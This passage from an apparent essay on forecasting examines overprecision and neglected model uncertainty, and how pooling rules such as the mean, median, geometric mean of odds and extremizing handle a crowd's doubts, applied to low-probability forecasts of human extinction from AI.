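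A shopkeeper who predicts next year's sales from past sales faces two kinds of uncertainty. Even if she knew the trend exactly, actual sales would scatter around it. This is within-model uncertainty, the uncertainty about an outcome that remains if a given set of assumptions is true. She may also have the trend wrong, and her uncertainty about which trend is right is across-model uncertainty. The argument-flaw floor is largely an allowance for across-model uncertainty, so it matters whether people include that uncertainty unprompted.

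### Predicting sales from a scatterplot

*Real and Assumed Information* (Augenblick, Backus and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. Its theory is that people can't think through every plausible model of a situation, so they assume one, reason correctly from it and overlook the fact that they assumed it. The paper illustrates this with two news sources. Suppose one is right 90% of the time and the other is no better than a coin toss. A reader sees a report from one of them that an event with even odds will happen, but she doesn't know which source it came from. If she assumes it was the reliable one, she thinks the event is 90% likely. If she assumes it wasn't, she stays at 50%. If she gave both possibilities equal weight, she would say 70%.

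Considering more than one model makes people less sure on average. The variance of a yes-or-no event is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. It averages 0.17 for readers who assume one model or the other, and it is 0.21 for a reader who considers both. More data makes people more sure on average, so a forecaster who has read a lot about AI may be very confident without ever having questioned the assumptions she started with.

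*Preregistration for TAO-RRT Project* (2024), the plan that the researchers wrote before collecting any data, sets out how they would test the theory. Participants see a scatterplot of sales over time. They move one slider to predict sales at a future date and another to show how uncertain they are, which the researchers convert into a variance. The correct variance is

σ²(1 + x̃²/Σxᵢ²)

where σ² is the variance of the dots around the trend, x̃ is the date of the prediction and the xᵢ are the dates of the dots. Multiplied out, this has a within-model part, σ², and an across-model part, σ²x̃²/Σxᵢ². The starting level of the trend is fixed at 100, so only its slope is in doubt, and a small mistake about the slope becomes a bigger mistake about sales further in the future.

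Each of the 40 problems comes in four versions, which makes 160 images. The table shows the variances for an invented problem with dots at dates 1 to 10 and a σ² of 16.

| Version | Within-model variance | Across-model variance | Perfect reasoner reports | Person who assumes one trend reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots only, predict date 25 | 16 | 26 | 42 | 16 |
| Dots only, predict date 15 | 16 | 9 | 25 | 16 |
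| True trend line shown, date 25 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| True trend line shown, noisier dots, date 25 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 42 |

Changing the date affects only the across-model part of the variance, and showing the true line removes that part, because the participant no longer has to guess the trend. In the noisier version, the researchers show the line but increase the scatter until the correct variance equals that of the original problem. A perfect reasoner would report a variance of 42 in both versions. Someone who forgets that she assumed a trend would report 42 in the noisier version but only 16 in the original, where part of the uncertainty comes from her own assumption.

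The main analysis compares the images using the equation

stated variance = β₀ + β₁ × within-model variance + β₂ × across-model variance + error

For a perfect reasoner, β₁ and β₂ would both be about 1. In the extreme version of the theory, where people consider only one model, β₁ is 1 and β₂ is 0. A β₂ of 0.4 would mean that people allow for only 40% of their uncertainty about the trend.

Each participant had 15 rounds, with 12 different problems in randomly chosen versions and three repeats. The repeats help distinguish input mistakes from changes of mind about the trend. The researchers planned to recruit 600 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and to drop anyone who failed the comprehension checks or never touched the uncertainty slider. *Model uncertainty and overprecision (TAO-RRT)* (Augenblick, 2024), the public registry entry, dates the experiment to October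 and November 2024 and reports that β₁ and β₂ had differed by 16 standard errors in a pilot a year earlier, far too much to be chance.

Little, Moore and colleagues (2025) report in *Assumptions, Disagreement, and Overprecision* that people's stated variances responded more to within-model than to across-model uncertainty, so β₂ was smaller than β₁. They also found that overprecision (stating too small a variance) increased with across-model uncertainty, so β₂ was below 1 and people left out at least some of their uncertainty about the trend.

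People may still have made some allowance for errors in their assumptions. The pilot can't show how much, because in a large enough sample even a small gap between two coefficients can be many standard errors wide. So this finding doesn't support treating a holistic forecast as though it contained no such allowance. An average can also hide large differences between people. A β₂ of 0.5 could mean that everyone makes half the right allowance, or that half of them make all of it and the rest make none. Aina (2025), introducing another online experiment, says that little is understood about how people update their beliefs under competing models, and asks whether they select one model or give some weight to several.

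The theory also predicts that people who see the same dots but assume different trends will make different predictions. If each person picks a trend with a probability equal to its chance of being true, the variance of their predictions equals the across-model variance. In the invented problem, a participant who assumes one trend can expect a squared error of 68: 16 from the scatter, 26 because the true trend may differ from the best estimate, and 26 because the trend she assumes may differ from it too. She reports 16 because she counts only the scatter. Her 90% interval, the range she thinks has a 90% chance of containing the outcome, would contain it about 57% of the time.

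The researchers found that disagreement rose with across-model uncertainty. According to the revised abstract of *Assumptions, Disagreement, and Overprecision*, participants focused on different plausible models but gave reasonable estimates of the uncertainty within their own. Outside the laboratory, economists' forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters were also overprecise, and more so on problems where the economists disagreed more. When people with the same information disagree widely, each of them may therefore be too sure. The theory implies that their average could still be accurate, so the choice of pooling rule matters.

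### Knowing about a gap without using it

Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, found that noticing how little they know is not enough to improve people's probability estimates. Their three experiments covered everyday quantities such as commuting times, house prices and temperatures. In a typical question, the researchers pick a full-time worker in Philadelphia at random and ask for the probability that this person's commute falls within each of several ranges. US Census Bureau data give the actual distribution of commuting times.

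A participant's answer should be more spread out than the census figures, because commutes vary between workers and she doesn't know exactly how they vary. If she believes that most people travel for 20 to 30 minutes, she should give some probability to being wrong about the typical commute.

To measure this, Soll and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. It is 0 if a person gives every range the same probability and 1 if she puts all the probability on one range. Their example is a hypothetical judge who estimates the finishing times of the 2016 Boston Marathon. His probabilities have a coefficient of 0.395 and the real times have one of 0.689, so his estimate is much less concentrated than the real distribution. But he is still not well calibrated, because he puts too much probability on the wrong ranges. He gives five to six hours the highest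 probability, 38%, when 57.6% of the runners took between three and four hours.

In the experiments, people's distributions were roughly as concentrated as the real ones, as if they had known the real ones exactly. They were aware that they didn't, but they didn't widen their answers to allow for it. In a 2015 study by Moore, Carter and Yang, which Soll and colleagues also discuss, people predicted where a ball would land after bouncing down through rows of pegs. They spread their answers more widely than the true distribution, but not enough to be calibrated, so some people make a partial allowance for their own uncertainty.

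A forecaster's written comments are therefore a poor guide to whether her probability allows for errors in her assumptions. She may sincerely say that she is deeply unsure about AI, yet give the probability that follows from her main argument.

### Missing branches and second answers

Older experiments tested the same failure by leaving possibilities out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system can fail, for a car that won't start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and other specific causes, plus one for "all other problems". Other participants saw a tree with several of the main branches removed. The probability they gave to "all other problems" should have been about six times as high to cover the missing branches, but it only roughly doubled. They gave most of the missing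 branches' probability to the causes still shown. Car mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such results, called support theory, in 1994. It holds that people judge the probability of a description of an event, not of the event itself. If s(A) is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for description A, the judged probability of A rather than B is

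P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

People think of less when they read a broad description than when they read a list of its parts, so if A covers A₁ and A₂, then its support s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂). In one study, people estimated on average that natural causes account for 58% of deaths, but estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

Support theory predicts that a forecast of extinction from AI will depend on which outcome the question or the forecaster breaks into parts. A forecaster who considers "extinction from AI" as a single item may give too little weight to routes she hasn't listed. If she considers "no extinction from AI" as a single item, she may also give too little weight to the many ways things could turn out fine. The theory therefore doesn't imply that extinction forecasts are generally too low.

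Other researchers kept the question the same but asked people to doubt their answers. In a 1980 study, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and asked how likely their answers were to be right. People who had to write down a reason against their chosen answer became better calibrated. Writing a reason in favour did not help, so the improvement didn't come just from spending longer on the question.

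In a 2009 study, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, then told them to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a second estimate based on those reasons. The average of the two estimates was more accurate than the first alone. A comparison group that simply estimated again gained almost nothing from averaging.

These instructions give people no facts about history or general knowledge, so if they improve an answer, the person must already have had something useful in mind that the first answer didn't fully reflect. For Koriat and colleagues' participants, this included reasons for doubt, so their original confidence was not an all-things-considered credence in the full sense.

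The date estimates support a narrower conclusion. A first guess can leave out useful information even if the person is honest about how far off it might be, so improving the guess doesn't show that she was overconfident. In the results on confidence, better calibration would show that people had been too sure of themselves, but not that they had found their errors. If a group is overconfident, anything that makes its members less sure will improve their calibration on average, even if the reasons they come up with have nothing to do with the mistakes they actually made.

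Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, tested a different prompt. They divided the whole range of outcomes into intervals and asked participants to estimate the probability of each. Overprecision fell significantly in all three experiments. This fits the fault-tree results, where people also gave more weight to possibilities they were shown.

### When doubt makes small probabilities too big

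The Berkeley theory predicts that people will give too little probability to events they consider unlikely. A large body of evidence suggests the opposite. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, ran online experiments with more than 3,000 participants and asked them how sure they were of their reasoning. In one kind of task, participants worked out a probability from a starting probability and a piece of evidence, then said how certain they were that the correct answer lay within two percentage points of theirs. They expressed at least some doubt about more than 90% of these answers.

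The more doubtful participants were, the closer their answers were to 50:50. They overestimated small probabilities and underestimated large ones. When Enke and Graeber made some tasks harder by writing the numbers as algebraic expressions or adding extra stages, people became less sure of themselves and their answers moved further towards the middle.

Enke and Graeber explain this with a model in which a person has only a noisy sense of the right answer and combines it with a default. If the noisy sense is S, the default is d and the weight on S is λ, her answer in simplified form is

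λS + (1 − λ)d

This is the same as the correction for errors that a forecast doesn't already allow for, with e = 1 − λ and r = d. A doubtful person has in effect already corrected her own estimate, and if her default is 50%, the correction is very large for a rare event. With λ at 0.98, an event that she would otherwise put at 0.1% becomes about 1.1%. Adding an argument-flaw floor would then raise a forecast that was already too high.

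The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI limits how strong this effect can have been. A forecaster who says 0.38% can't have given a default of 50% more than 0.76% of the weight, because 0.76% of 50% is already 0.38%. But even that small weight could account for her whole forecast if her reasoning put the risk at zero. Her default could also easily have been something other than 50%.

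The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In the probability puzzles, participants had all the information they needed and doubted only whether they had processed it correctly. In the scatterplot experiments, participants had to guess the trend, and many probably didn't notice that they were guessing. People can allow for errors in difficult arithmetic without allowing for errors in an assumption they don't know they have made. This can't be the whole explanation, because Enke and Graeber found the same pull towards the middle in forecasts of economic variables, where participants weren't given a model. Enke and Graeber also leave open whether awareness of possible errors causes the pull or only accompanies the noisy thinking that causes it.

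### Whether narrow intervals are beliefs

Much of the research on overprecision relies on people's 90% intervals, which Soll and colleagues note can contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern dispute what this shows. They ask readers to give 90% intervals for four quantities, including the population of the United Kingdom in 2020 and the height of an aircraft carrier, and bet that at least one interval will miss. (A perfectly calibrated person would also miss at least one 34% of the time, so a single round proves little about any individual.)

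They think people may be giving up some accuracy to be more informative. Someone who says that the UK has between one million and one billion inhabitants is certain to be right but tells her listener almost nothing. In ordinary conversation, a narrower answer is more useful even though it is more likely to be wrong. If people give narrow answers in experiments for the same reason, their intervals are closer to good guesses than to statements of what they believe, and they may be much less sure than the intervals suggest.

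Dorst compares this to the Stroop test, in which people asked to name the colour of a word's ink sometimes say the word instead. Their mistake doesn't show that they are irrational, because reading words automatically is generally a good habit. He accepts that his account leaves unexplained why the mind doesn't work out a probability first and then choose an informative guess, since keeping the two tasks separate would seem better.

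*A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* reports evidence for overprecision from experiments in which people gave a single estimate instead of an interval and faced different penalties for guessing too high or too low. If guessing too low is penalized three times as heavily as guessing too high, the best answer is the one that a person thinks has a 75% chance of being high enough. The less the person knows, the further they should move from their best guess to reach it. People moved less than their actual knowledge warranted. A wish to give an informative interval can't explain this, since they gave only one number and had a reason to choose it well. *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* also bears on that explanation, because a person who had offered a narrow interval only to be helpful would have no reason to be especially surprised when it missed.

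A preference for informative answers also doesn't easily explain the scatterplot results. It should make people understate uncertainty from any source, and it seems to give them no reason to respond more to visible scatter than to doubt about the trend. Both explanations could still be true. People could narrow all their answers to be informative, and narrow some further because they overlook possible errors in their assumptions.

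The dispute matters less for a forecast of extinction, because the forecaster gives the probability of one specified event and has no interval she could narrow to make her answer more useful. Even so, 0.1% may sound more informative than 10%.

### From laboratory tasks to rare events

Knowledge of a subject doesn't reliably prevent overprecision. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* cites research in which experts made more accurate predictions than novices but also stated them more precisely, so the two groups were often about equally overprecise. The economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the car mechanics fit this pattern. An AI researcher's expertise therefore doesn't guarantee that her forecast allows for errors in the assumptions common in her field.

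A potentially more important difference is that superforecasters would have scored worse in tournaments if they had regularly been too sure. This feedback should teach people to be less sure, though *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* interprets the persistence of overprecision as a sign that they may not fully learn this. The paid participants who looked at scatterplots had no comparable selection or practice. It would be reasonable to expect superforecasters to have a higher β₂ than those participants on questions about next year's politics, but superforecasters have had no outcomes to learn from on questions about 2100.

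Moving from variances to rare events is harder, because neglecting a wrong assumption has its largest proportional effect in the tails of a distribution. Suppose the shop in the invented sales problem will close if sales fall at least 12 below the best prediction. With normally distributed errors, a variance of 16 gives a 0.13% chance of closure, while the correct variance of 42 gives 3.2%, over 20 times as high. A participant who assumed a gloomier trend, one standard deviation below the best estimate, would say 4.2%. The same neglect therefore makes some people's forecasts far too low and others' too high, depending on which trend they assumed.

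Forecasters of human extinction have no past cases from which to calculate these variances, and nobody can show them the true trend line. To apply the laboratory results to them, someone must judge which alternative assumptions are plausible and how dangerous the world would be if each were true. The made-up forecaster's argument gave a 0.1% risk, and fully allowing for a flaw raised her estimate to 0.395%. Under the extreme version of the Berkeley theory, she would report 0.1%. If she allowed for half the chance of a flaw, she would report about 0.25%. A pull towards 50% with a weight of just 1% would raise the 0.395% to about 0.9%.

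## How pooling rules keep or discard a crowd's doubts

A forecaster who never questions their assumptions makes no allowance for those assumptions being wrong. A crowd of such forecasters can still produce a forecast that includes this allowance if its members make different assumptions and a suitable formula combines their forecasts. Formulas that combine many forecasts into one are called pooling rules, and the common ones give very different results at low probabilities.

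### A crowd can allow for errors that its members ignore

Suppose that several sets of assumptions about an event X are plausible. Augenblick and colleagues call them models. Model m has a probability wₘ of being true, and if it is true, the event has a probability pₘ. Someone who considered every model would state

P(X) = Σ wₘpₘ = p̄

In their theory, people pick one model, take it as true and state its pₘ. If each person picks model m with probability wₘ, the average forecast approaches Σ wₘpₘ as the crowd grows. This is p̄ again, even if nobody in the crowd stated or considered it.

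The same assumption determines how much the crowd disagrees. A little algebra splits the variance of a yes-or-no event in two:

p̄(1 − p̄) = Σ wₘpₘ(1 − pₘ) + Σ wₘ(pₘ − p̄)²

The left side is the uncertainty of someone who considered every model. The first sum is the average uncertainty of people who each consider only one. The second sum is the uncertainty they neglect, which is also the variance of their forecasts around the crowd's mean. In the example of the two news sources, readers who assumed one model forecast 90% or 50%. Each forecast was 20 percentage points from the full answer of 70%, so these readers neglected 0.2² = 0.04 of the variance. Little and colleagues state the same equality between neglected uncertainty and disagreement in general form.

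This bears directly on argument-flaw floors. Take an argument that has a 90% chance of being sound, with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe if it is and a 10% risk if it isn't. In a crowd of a hundred, ninety people accept the argument and say 0.2%, while ten reject it and say 10%. The mean is

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.18%

which is what Ord and colleagues' formula for a flawed argument gives with the same inputs. A reader who then adds his own 10% allowance for a flaw gets 2.06%. He has counted the doubt twice, although no member of the crowd had counted it even once.

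The most demanding of the several conditions for this result is that an assumption's popularity matches its probability of being true. If only two people in the hundred had rejected the argument, the mean would have been about 0.4%, and if thirty had, it would have been 3.1%. People pick up assumptions from their training and their friends, and nothing guarantees that the share who hold an assumption matches its probability. They also have to choose independently. If everyone follows whoever speaks first, the mean is 0.2% nine times in ten and 10% one time in ten, which is right on average but badly wrong in any particular crowd.

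The size of the crowd also matters. If a model has a 10% probability of being true, there is a 35% chance that nobody in a crowd of ten adopts it. If the probability is 1%, there is a 41% chance that nobody adopts it even in a crowd of 89. A model that nobody has thought of will be missing from a crowd of any size.

*Preregistration for TAO-RRT Project* lists well-calibrated average beliefs among the theory's predictions and attributes them to this assumption about how people choose models. In the scatterplot experiment, disagreement would probably have risen with across-model uncertainty even if people had favoured the wrong trend lines, so the rise is better evidence about why people disagree than about whether their average can be trusted. In *The Wisdom of a Confused Crowd*, Mailath and Samuelson (2018) study a stylised prediction market whose traders update their beliefs correctly but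 reason from different models. They point out that it is then no longer obvious that the market's outcome reflects what the traders know.

Discussion can change the forecasts without anyone learning a new fact about the world. Augenblick and colleagues describe two people who hold contrary news reports, each trusting only their own source. They say 90% and 10%. Exchanging reports moves neither of them, because each thinks the other's source is worthless. If they accept instead that either source could be the reliable one, they move to 70% and 30%, and they agree on 50% only once they have shared both the reports and the doubts. (The average of their original forecasts was already 50%.)

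If the hundred forecasters talked until they all took both possibilities seriously, everyone would say 1.18%. The mean would stay the same, but the median would rise almost sixfold. Agreement can therefore mean that people have thought through each other's assumptions, or that they all started from the same one.

### One crowd, four answers

The median of this crowd is 0.2% and its mean is 1.18%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together and takes the hundredth root, which amounts to averaging the log-odds. A forecast of 0.2% has log-odds of −6.21 and one of 10% has log-odds of −2.20, so the crowd's average is −5.81, or about 0.30%. Some organisers then extremize the pooled forecast, moving it further towards 0 or 1. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5, for example, gives −8.72, or about 0.016%.

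| Crowd | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | The same, extremized by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 say 0.2%, 10 say 10% | 0.2% | 1.18% | 0.30% | 0.016% |
| 90 say 0.2%, 10 say 50% | 0.2% | 5.18% | 0.37% | 0.023% |
| 90 say 0.002%, 10 say 10% | 0.002% | 1.00% | 0.005% | 0.00003% |
| All 100 say 1.18% | 1.18% | 1.18% | 1.18% | 0.13% |

For the first crowd, the highest pooled answer is about 70 times the lowest. The largest illustrative correction for unpriced error raised the superforecasters' 0.38% less than eightfold. So an argument about floors should start with how the organisers pooled the forecasts.

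The case for the median is that it resists mistakes. It is unaffected if the ten people at 10% misread the question or typed 10 when they meant 0.10, but it is also unaffected if they had a good reason for their forecast. When most people consider an event very unlikely, usually only a minority hold the assumptions under which it is likely, so the median tends to leave out the people whose forecasts would have supplied the allowance for error.

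The mean keeps that part. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the law of total probability gives 5.5%, whereas the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. The mean is also the natural choice for someone weighing expected losses, because these are proportional to the probability. But a few high forecasts can dominate it. In the first crowd, the ten people who said 10% account for 85% of the 1.18% mean. If they meant only "unlikely", most of that mean comes from loose wording.

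The mean can also mislead when it is applied over many years. Suppose two experts put an institution's chance of failing each year at 10% and 0.1%. The mean is about 5%, which suggests that the institution will last about 20 years. But if each expert is equally likely to be right, its expected life is the average of 10 and 1,000 years, or 505 years. Each year the institution survives is evidence for the lower figure, so its estimated chance of failure should fall over time instead of staying at 5%.

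Advocates of the geometric mean of odds argue that it makes better use of well-informed forecasters. If an outsider says 10% and an insider says one in 1,000, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.04%. If the insider says one in 10,000 instead, the arithmetic mean is still about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 0.33%. Advocates also cite external Bayesianity, which means that if everyone agrees on how strongly a new piece of evidence bears on the event, pooling the forecasts and then updating gives the same answer as updating each forecast and then pooling. Christian Genest showed in 1984 that only this rule and its weighted versions have this property.

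The mean fails this test. If two forecasters put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2% and 10%, and new evidence multiplies the odds by ten, pooling first gives 35%, while updating first gives 27%. Defenders of the mean reply that the evidence should also change how far the reader trusts each forecaster. The forecaster who said 10% thought the evidence more likely to appear, and if the reader weights both forecasters in proportion to how likely they thought it was, updating first also gives 35%.

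Another of their objections matters more for extinction. Under the geometric mean of odds, a single forecast of zero makes the pooled forecast zero, whatever the other forecasts are. Very small forecasts also pull the pooled figure down, though less severely. If one of the ninety people at 0.2% changed her forecast to 10⁻¹², the pooled figure would fall by a fifth, from 0.30% to 0.24%, while the mean would hardly move. A number like 10⁻¹² is typical of a scientist who reports a calculated risk without asking whether the calculation might be wrong. The rule is therefore most sensitive to the forecasts for which an argument-flaw floor is most needed. Its advocates can answer that a well-calibrated forecaster who expects to be scored would never state such a number without overwhelming evidence, and that may well be true of a selected crowd.

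Much of this dispute over pooling rules is about whether each person has stated P(X|A), the probability of X under one assumption, or P(X), the probability after weighing all the assumptions. If ninety people report what follows from one assumption and ten report what follows from a rival one, the law of total probability implies taking the mean of their probabilities. If everyone has already weighed all the assumptions and they differ because they hold different evidence, averaging their log-odds is easier to defend.

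Past scores slightly favour the geometric mean of odds. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.116, against 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean, when all three gave more weight to recent forecasts. Without that weighting, they scored between 0.130 and 0.138, so the weighting mattered more than the choice of rule. The forecasts ranged from 1% to 99%, so the comparison didn't cover probabilities as low as 0.2%. Brier scores could hardly separate the rules at that level. If the true risk were 1.18%, a forecast of 0.30% would have an expected Brier score less than 0.0001 worse than a forecast of 1.18%.

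### Why organisers extremize

Extremizing corrects a defect of averages. One reason for it, given in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), is that the probability scale is compressed at its ends. Someone who believes 1% can overstate it by a lot but understate it by less than one percentage point, so random errors push the mean towards 50%. Suppose everyone in a crowd believes 1%, but half state log-odds that are 2 too high and half state log-odds that are 2 too low. Their forecasts are then about 7% and 0.14%, with a mean of 3.5%. The median doesn't have this defect, and arguably neither does the mean of the log-odds.

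The other reason is that forecasters know different things. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity (2014)* observes that even people who study the same articles may use different parts of them. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two forecasters each hold a separate piece of evidence that divides the odds by four. Each forecasts 20%, so any average of the two is also 20%. Someone with both pieces would divide the odds by 16 and forecast 5.9%, which is what extremizing by a factor of 2 gives. If both forecasters had held the same piece, 20% would have been right.

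In a more extreme case, a dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the highest card wins. The first two players each look at their own card and give the third a 50% chance of winning. Neither would say that if they held the king, so the third player must have it, but every average of the two forecasts is 50%. Multiplying the log-odds also leaves the forecast at 50%, because they are zero. A rule that uses only the forecasts can't always be right, because the answer depends on the information behind them.

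Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, turned extremizing into a formula with one parameter and tested it on forecasts of geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The formula did better than the plain mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds without extremizing. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, an essay from the effective altruism community, argues that analysts can choose the parameter freely, so good results may partly reflect hindsight. For example, Metaculus users were underconfident by 22% before 2020 on one measure and by only 4% afterwards, so a factor fitted to the earlier years would have pushed the later forecasts too far towards 0% or 100%.

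At low probabilities, small differences in the factor change the result a lot. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden found that, in one theoretical setting, a factor of 1.73 gives the best worst-case performance, provided that each extra forecast adds less than the last. For the crowd of a hundred, that factor gives 0.004%, compared with 0.016% for a factor of 1.5. A factor of 2.5, which has also been tried on the Metaculus questions, gives 0.00005%.

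The direction is open to question too. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts (2017)* asks when a pooled forecast should become less extreme instead of more. Multiplying the log-odds moves a forecast away from 50%, which makes sense if the forecasters started there. If they started from some other prior probability, their separate evidence is whatever moved them away from that, and the formula becomes

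pooled log-odds = prior + factor × (average − prior)

with every term in log-odds. With a prior of 5% and a factor of 1.5, the crowd's 0.30% falls to 0.07%. With a prior of 0.01%, it *rises* to 1.6%, because the forecasters' evidence has made them more worried than they were at the start. Two readers can apply the same factor to the same forecasts and end up on opposite sides of the original figure.

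This leaves open how to treat doubts that everybody shares. A forecaster who knows she has seen only part of the evidence holds back from an extreme forecast. Extremizing removes some of that caution because the crowd as a whole has seen more than she has. But she may also be holding back because the whole crowd relies on an argument that could be wrong. In the last row of the table, all hundred people say 1.18%, after each allowing for a 10% chance that the argument is flawed. Even if their combined evidence proved that the risk is zero when the argument is sound, the chance that it is flawed would still contribute a risk of 1%. Extremizing gives 0.13%, far below that 1% floor, which every one of them accepts.

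Reducing the 1% would be fair if the forecasters had tested the argument separately. If each had looked for a flaw in a different place and found none, the crowd would have better grounds for trusting the argument than any one forecaster would have alone. But if a hundred people read the same summary and each put the chance of a flaw at 10%, their estimates together provide little more information than one of them would.

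### When the whole crowd is wrong together

A shared error is a mistake that most of a crowd make together. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates such errors from harmless ones. In its example, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and players give the probability of two heads. A player who knows nothing more says 25%. If she hears the result of the first toss, she says 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and her forecasts vary because she has information. If she also wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she says 60% or 0%. These forecasts average 30%, and the extra five points are bias. If she instead hears the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one, she says 50% or 0%, and this variation is noise because it is unrelated to the two tosses she is forecasting.

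In the general model, the event happens if a hidden quantity Z*, the sum of all the signals that bear on it, is above zero. The forecaster relies on her own reading of those signals, Z₀. With the variance of Z* set to 1,

bias = E[Z₀] − E[Z*]

information = Cov(Z₀, Z*)

noise = Var(Z₀) − Cov(Z₀, Z*)

To estimate bias, noise and information separately, Satopää and colleagues have to assume that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. A forecaster who knew about her errors and corrected for them would produce the same pattern of forecasts as someone who made no errors but had less information, so nobody could tell the two apart from their track records. The model therefore counts as bias and noise only the errors that forecasters haven't allowed for, while a doubt that a forecaster has already allowed for looks like a lack of information.

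When researchers applied the model to the geopolitical tournaments, they found that training, teamwork and tracking talent had all improved forecasts mainly by reducing noise. Even training meant to reduce bias worked mostly this way. Pooling might not remove all of this noise. Averaging cancels noise that is independent between forecasters, but the model counts as noise any variation across questions that is unrelated to the outcomes. If a crowd were misled in one direction on one question and in the other direction on the next, its errors would balance over many questions and count as noise, even though everyone was wrong together on each question.

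How much pooling helps depends on the correlation between people's errors. If N forecasters' errors each have variance s² and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

As the crowd grows, the second part shrinks toward zero, leaving ρs². A hundred forecasters are about as good as nine independent ones if their correlation is 0.1, and about as good as two if it is 0.5. Forecasters who read the same reports and start from the same base rates could easily have correlations of that size, but nobody can measure them for forecasts of extinction. Satopää and colleagues say that separating noise from bias in forecasts of one event is difficult and arguably impossible.

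Changing the pooling rule doesn't fix this. Suppose everyone starts from the same mistaken base rate, and the right one would have tripled their odds. The median and the geometric mean of odds are too low by a factor of three, and at these probabilities the mean is too low by nearly as much. Extremizing the geometric mean by 1.5 increases the error to a factor of 5.2.

Several methods ask people to estimate the average of everyone else's forecasts as well as give their own. Someone with private evidence usually expects others to rely more on common knowledge, so the gap between her two answers hints at how far common knowledge is pulling the average. This can help only if somebody has a reason to differ from the crowd. If no one has noticed an assumption, it will be built into both people's own forecasts and their guesses about others' forecasts.

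A pooling rule could also weight forecasters by skill. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) separates general methods, such as simple averages and prediction markets, from customised ones that need data on past performance. For extinction forecasts, the weights would have to come from short-range questions. A forecaster's record on elections may show that she is careful, but it gives little idea of whether she shares the crowd's blind spots about AI.

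### What counts as the argument

The A in Ord and colleagues' formula stands for one argument, but a crowd has no single argument, and its members can reach the same number for different reasons. One forecaster may think that AI won't be powerful enough by 2100 to cause extinction, another that people will keep control of it, and a third that even a hostile AI couldn't kill everyone. If any of these reasons is sound, the risk is low, so the danger is serious only if all three fail. If each has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, all three fail one time in 1,000. If the risk of extinction in that case is 10%, the floor is only 0.01%.

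The crowd's reasons work here like independent arguments for the safety of a particle accelerator, but averaging the forecasts doesn't capture their combined strength. A forecaster who relies on one reason, and allows for its failing, gives a probability of about 1%, and the average of three such forecasts is still 1%. Extremizing by a factor of 2 gives the correct figure of 0.01%, so extremizing is right in this case even though the forecasters' doubts are about their own arguments.

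Having three reasons helps much less if they share even a small weakness. Suppose there is a 2% chance that AI progress will be far more sudden than anyone expects, in which case all three reasons fail. Even if each reason still has a 10% chance of failing overall, the chance that they all fail rises from 0.1% to about 2%, nearly all of it from the shared weakness, and the floor rises from 0.01% to 0.2%.

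Other reasons contradict each other. One forecaster expects slow progress and therefore little danger this century, while another expects fast progress that also solves the problem of control. They can't both be right, so neither reason is a backup for the other. The reasons do cover different cases, and if the risk is 0.2% in each, it is 0.2% whichever forecaster is right about the pace. But neither forecaster has considered fast progress without control, and no way of pooling their forecasts will account for that case.

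For a crowd, then, A is best defined as the claims that nearly all of its forecasts need. A reader who has the forecasters' explanations can look for these claims by asking how many forecasts would change if each premise were false. If some forecasters rely on a premise and the rest reject it, the mean already makes some allowance for the premise being false. If everyone relies on it and nobody has allowed for it being false, the pooled forecast is conditional on it under every pooling rule, and the correction (1 − e)q + e·r applies, with e as the chance of that shared error. With a median, e may also have to cover doubts that the pooling discarded. A reader who sees only the first crowd's median of 0.2%, and puts r at 10%, needs an e of 10% just to restore the effect of the ten people who said 10%.

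## How often events given very low probabilities have happened

Past forecasts of ordinary events show how much correction people's low probabilities have needed, although forecasts of extinction cannot be checked this way. Researchers can collect resolved forecasts of a few percent or less and count how many of the events occurred. If a forecaster gave 2% to each of 200 unrelated events, about four should have happened. Twelve would mean that she had allowed far too little for error. None would suggest that she had overcorrected, because accurate forecasts of 2% would produce that result less than 2% of the time.

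Suppose events that a forecaster put at q happened with frequency f. If the gap f − q comes from error she didn't allow for, it equals e(r − q), where e is again the chance of such an error and r is the probability of the event given such an error. The count measures this whole correction, but not e and r separately. When events given 5% happen 10% of the time, e could be about 5% with an r of 100%, or 50% with an r of 15%. A reader correcting her next forecast of the same kind doesn't need to know which, but a reader who wants to apply the correction to extinction does, because r may be very different there.

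### Experts, volunteers and Metaculus users

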